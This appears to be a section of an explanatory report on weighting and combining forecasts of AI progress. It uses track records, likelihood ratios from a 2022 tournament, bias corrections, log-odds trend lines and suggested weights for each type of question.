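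For predicted dates, it is better to average the probabilities that people give for each year than to average the dates themselves. Suppose an insider is nearly sure that human-level AI will arrive between 2028 and 2032, and a skeptic is nearly sure it will arrive between 2098 and 2102. Averaging their dates gives 2063 to 2067, which both consider almost impossible. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, call this kind of averaging a common and rather severe mistake. In one of their examples, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200, but the average of the experts' median estimates was 533. Combining the experts' full probability distributions and taking the median of the result came quite close to 200.

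### Weights from past accuracy

Neither average takes account of who has been right before. In 1969 the economists Bates and Granger suggested weighting forecasters in inverse proportion to their past squared errors:

$$w_i = \frac{1/E_i}{\sum_j 1/E_j},$$

where $E_i$ is forecaster $i$'s average squared error. For yes-or-no questions, this is the Brier score. The combined forecast is then $\sum_i w_i p_i$.

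The invented forecasters Ines and Paul scored 0.33 and 0.24, so Ines would get about 42% of the weight and Paul the rest. If the taxi service in Rome had opened, they would have scored 0.06 and 0.51, and Ines would have got 89%. With only three questions, one event can more than double a forecaster's weight.

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, reports that a simple average of forecasts often beats more sophisticated weights. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, and the usual explanation is that estimating the weights adds errors. The review recommends the simple average when there is little past data or when conditions have changed since the forecasters built their track records, and both are true of AI.

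But Cooke, who helped devise a well-known system for weighting experts by performance, has evidence in its favor. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke 2018) describes the system. Experts first answer test questions from their own field, giving ranges that they are 90% sure contain the answer. They earn weight if their ranges contain the truth about 90% of the time, and more weight if the ranges are narrow. Cooke and colleagues checked the system on 49 studies with 530 experts. They set the weights using about 80% of each study's test questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies.

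These two results are compatible, because weights should help most when forecasters differ greatly in skill and the new questions resemble the old ones. In Cooke's tests, the new questions came from the same study as the old ones. The experts also differed greatly in skill, since Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 earlier studies were statistically accurate.

AI forecasting programs differ just as much. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a Metaculus contest in which a team of the ten best programs finished only 0.26 points per question behind ten professional forecasters. A team of all 274 programs finished 12.08 points behind.

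### How far the 2022 tournament favors the experts

The four AI results from the 2022 tournament show how easily someone could give a good record too much weight. The experts had given each outcome a higher probability than the superforecasters had, by a factor of about 2.3 for MATH, 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for the gold medal. Each ratio measures how strongly that result favors the experts. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply:

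$$\frac{21.4}{9.3}\times\frac{25}{7.2}\times\frac{43.5}{20.1}\times\frac{8.6}{2.3}\approx 65.$$

Someone who began with no preference would then favor the experts by 65 to 1, which gives them more than 98% of the weight.

The four results were not independent, however. Three were scores by language models, and the fourth, like MATH, was in mathematics. All four depended on whether language models would improve quickly after 2022, so anyone who expected that would have done well on all of them. If they count as one shared surprise, the right figure is the geometric mean of the four ratios, $65^{1/4}\approx 2.8$, which gives the experts about 74% of the weight. Counting them as two separate surprises would give about 8 to 1. The right ratio is probably a little above 2.8, because success on school exams did not guarantee a gold medal three years later.

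If the experts give a 30% chance of some new test score and the superforecasters give 10%, odds of 2.8 to 1 in the experts' favor produce a combined forecast of 25%, while odds of 65 to 1 produce almost 30%.

These ratios also depend on which unlikely events happened. If AI had failed to win gold, that result would have favored the superforecasters by only 97.7 to 91.4, or 1.07 to 1, so it would take about twenty such failures to cancel one success.

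Neither figure applies to other kinds of question. On the price of hydrogen, the superforecasters were off by $3 a kilogram and the experts by $4, so the formula for past accuracy would give the superforecasters 64% of the weight. On carbon capture, it would give them 78%. The results don't help with weighting forecasts about the distant future either, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions and their views on the risks humanity faces by 2100.

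### Correcting for bias

Adjusting a group's forecasts before combining them makes sense if the group is always wrong in the same direction. But many crowds need no general adjustment. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarizes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts, in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened. The analysis did find systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

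Todd's rule for company leaders is to multiply their timelines by one to three. It can be tested on some of their best-known forecasts.

| Forecast | Stated wait | Actual wait | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, 2025: a Millennium Prize problem | 18 months | 20 months | 1.1 |
| Amodei, 2025: 90% of code, at Anthropic only | 6 months | 9 to 18 months | 1.5 to 3 |
| Brin, 2012: self-driving cars for ordinary people | 5 years | 5 to 8 years | 1 to 1.6 |
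| Musk, 2019: a million robotaxis | Up to 2 years | Over 7 years | More than 3 |
| Fields, 2016: Ford taxis without steering wheels | 5 years | Ford gave up | None |

The rule works for the first three forecasts and fails for the last two. No factor can correct a forecast about a product that the company cancels. Simon and Newell's chess forecast, from an earlier period, would have needed a factor of four. Stretching a deadline is therefore reasonable for software that a company already has in use, but not for a new physical product.

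Stretching also changes who looks accurate. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one of five settled predictions as correct. The misses include Amodei's forecast about code and OpenAI's Sam Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The ledger gives no credit for near misses and deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its 20% success rate probably understates how accurate company leaders are in general.

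Judging by recent years, surveys of researchers may need the opposite correction. AI proved top-level theorems in about a fifth of the time that researchers had expected in 2016, which could be a reason to move all their predicted dates earlier.

But applying this correction to the 2016 survey would have made its forecasts for the years up to 2023 worse. Alexander judged that the researchers had got the overall pace "just right," and in Levermore's grading, dividing every predicted wait by just 1.5 would have given them a worse Brier score than answering 50% to every question. Someone going by the mathematics results alone would have divided by five. The right correction also varied by task, since the researchers' date for laundry was already too early.

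A trend line needs no theory about anyone's bias, but the forecaster has to choose what to extend and from where. Test scores can't pass 100%, so it is usually better to extend the log-odds of the score $s$ than the score itself:

$$\ln\frac{s_t}{1-s_t} = a + bt.$$

This avoids the straight-line mistake that Todd admits to.

A trend forecast can depend heavily on its starting point, as it does for FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best score around the start of 2025 as 2% before OpenAI's o3 model and 24% after it. By the end of the year it was 40.7%. Extending the log-odds trend for nine more months gives about 91% from the lower starting point and 55% from the higher one. The actual score in September 2026 was 94%. A forecaster who treated o3 as a one-time jump and started from 24% would have predicted far too low a score, but nobody could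 have been sure at the time that this was a mistake. A trend line is still a good place to begin, as long as the forecaster tries more than one starting point and explains any departure from the trend.

### Weights by type of question

The Metaculus forecasters whom Open Philanthropy studied underestimated test scores but overestimated computing power and publication counts, so no single set of weights can suit every question. The following weights are reasonable starting points, but they are judgments.

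| Type of question | Starting weights | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term benchmark | Trend line 1/2, AI specialists 1/3, superforecasters 1/6 | Moderate |
| Limits of a method | Critics 1/2, developers 1/2 | Weak |
| Adoption | Measured growth in use 1/2, superforecasters 1/4, insiders 1/4 | Weak |
| Profit | Company accounts 1/2, company forecasts 1/4, critics 1/4 | Very weak |
| Distant human-level AI | Researcher surveys 1/3, superforecasters 1/3, groups with published models 1/3 | Very weak |

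**Near-term benchmarks.** The trend line gets half the weight because it beat the typical participant in 2022 and because panelists in 2026 expected task length to grow more slowly than its recent trend. AI specialists get twice as much weight as superforecasters, rather than 2.8 times as much, because in 2026 the superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than the experts. For METR's task length at the end of 2026, the trend gives about 6.4 hours, while the experts forecast 3.4 and the superforecasters 3.5. Task length grows by doubling, so the weighted average should use logarithms, which gives 4.7 hours. In October, Todd's forecast of six hours seemed on track, so the trend alone may turn out to be more accurate.

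**Limits of a method.** Critics were right about the limits of 1960s programs and expert systems, but Minsky and Papert were wrong about networks with more layers, and LeCun was wrong about what models could learn from text. The weights in the table apply only to claims about whether an existing method can do a task, not to predictions of when a better method will appear. A claim that no method will ever do the task deserves almost no weight. The evidence is weak because it consists of famous cases that people remember because of how they ended.

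Insiders have usually predicted adoption too early, so their dates should be moved later before being averaged with other forecasts. But relying on the skeptics instead would also have been a mistake, as Brooks's forecast for driverless taxis showed. Todd reports that most forecasters on his panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Measured growth, such as the yearly doubling Mayland used for driverless trips, isn't biased by a forecaster's stake in the outcome, but it can still be a poor guide if regulators intervene.

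**Profit.** Revenue and profit need separate forecasts, because a company can triple its sales and still lose money. Almost everyone forecast too little revenue, so recent growth is the best starting point for revenue forecasts. For profit, the best source is the company's accounts, including commitments that don't appear on the balance sheet. Company leaders and professional critics both gain from being believed, and neither group has a long record on this question, so the remaining weight might as well be split equally between them.

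**Distant human-level AI.** Nobody has a track record of predicting this, and accuracy on short-term questions is a poor substitute. Research on other subjects doesn't settle the matter either. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* found surprisingly few studies that compared experts with generalists, and in the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Without good evidence that one source is better, equal weights are the natural choice. The forecasts must first refer to the same milestone, since AI that can replace the best AI researchers and AI that can do every occupation more cheaply than people could arrive decades apart.

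AI systems may soon deserve a place in these averages. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to unusual ones. For now, they can reasonably share the superforecasters' weight on near-term benchmarks, but we have less reason to trust them on the more distant question of human-level AI.

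### Questions to ask a forecaster

Most forecasts people see come from interviews or posts, not forecasting tournaments. Four questions help readers decide how much weight to give such a forecast.

1. What have you predicted before, and with what dates? Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, sort the signs of forecasting skill into five groups. Past accuracy is generally the best guide and subject expertise, such as a degree or publications, the worst.
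2. What probability do you give it? When Eric Schmidt predicted AI mathematicians, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy." That sounds like 1%, but without a number nobody can score it.
3. Which of your reasons can I check? Steinhardt listed the improvements he expected in language models, so readers could later see which had happened. LeCun's calculation about errors was also useful, because it exposed the assumption that turned out to be false.
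4. What do you gain if I believe you? A stake doesn't make a forecast wrong, but it is a reason to ask for better evidence. A bet at stated odds, like Brundage's, gives the forecaster something to lose as well.

### Are the records long enough?

Someone could object that almost nobody in AI has a record long enough to justify these weights. Atanasov and Himmelstein advise tournament organizers to start with thousands of people, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and pick the top 2%. The 2022 AI results amount to little more than one surprise. On this view, unequal weights mostly reflect luck, and the research on simple averages supports weighting everyone equally.

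Ranking good forecasters does take a long record, as the objection says, but a much shorter one can identify a bad forecaster. Suppose an expert gives ten ranges and says each has a 90% chance of containing the answer. Colson and Cooke calculate that a well-calibrated expert would have only a 7% chance of missing three or more, a 1% chance of missing four or more, and a 0.2% chance of missing five or more. Ten questions are therefore enough to detect serious overconfidence, if the questions are reasonably independent.

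Forecasters can also build a track record on other subjects. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variation in how accurately people forecast a wide range of events. The top fifth of those who took it forecast about as well as known superforecasters. The test is a good way to choose generalists, although the superforecasters' results on AI in 2022 show that general skill is not always enough.

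Equal weights ignore whatever evidence the track records provide. Giving one source modestly more weight is a compromise that does little harm if it is wrong. If experts forecast 30% and superforecasters forecast 10%, for example, giving the experts twice the weight raises the combined forecast from 20% to only about 23%.
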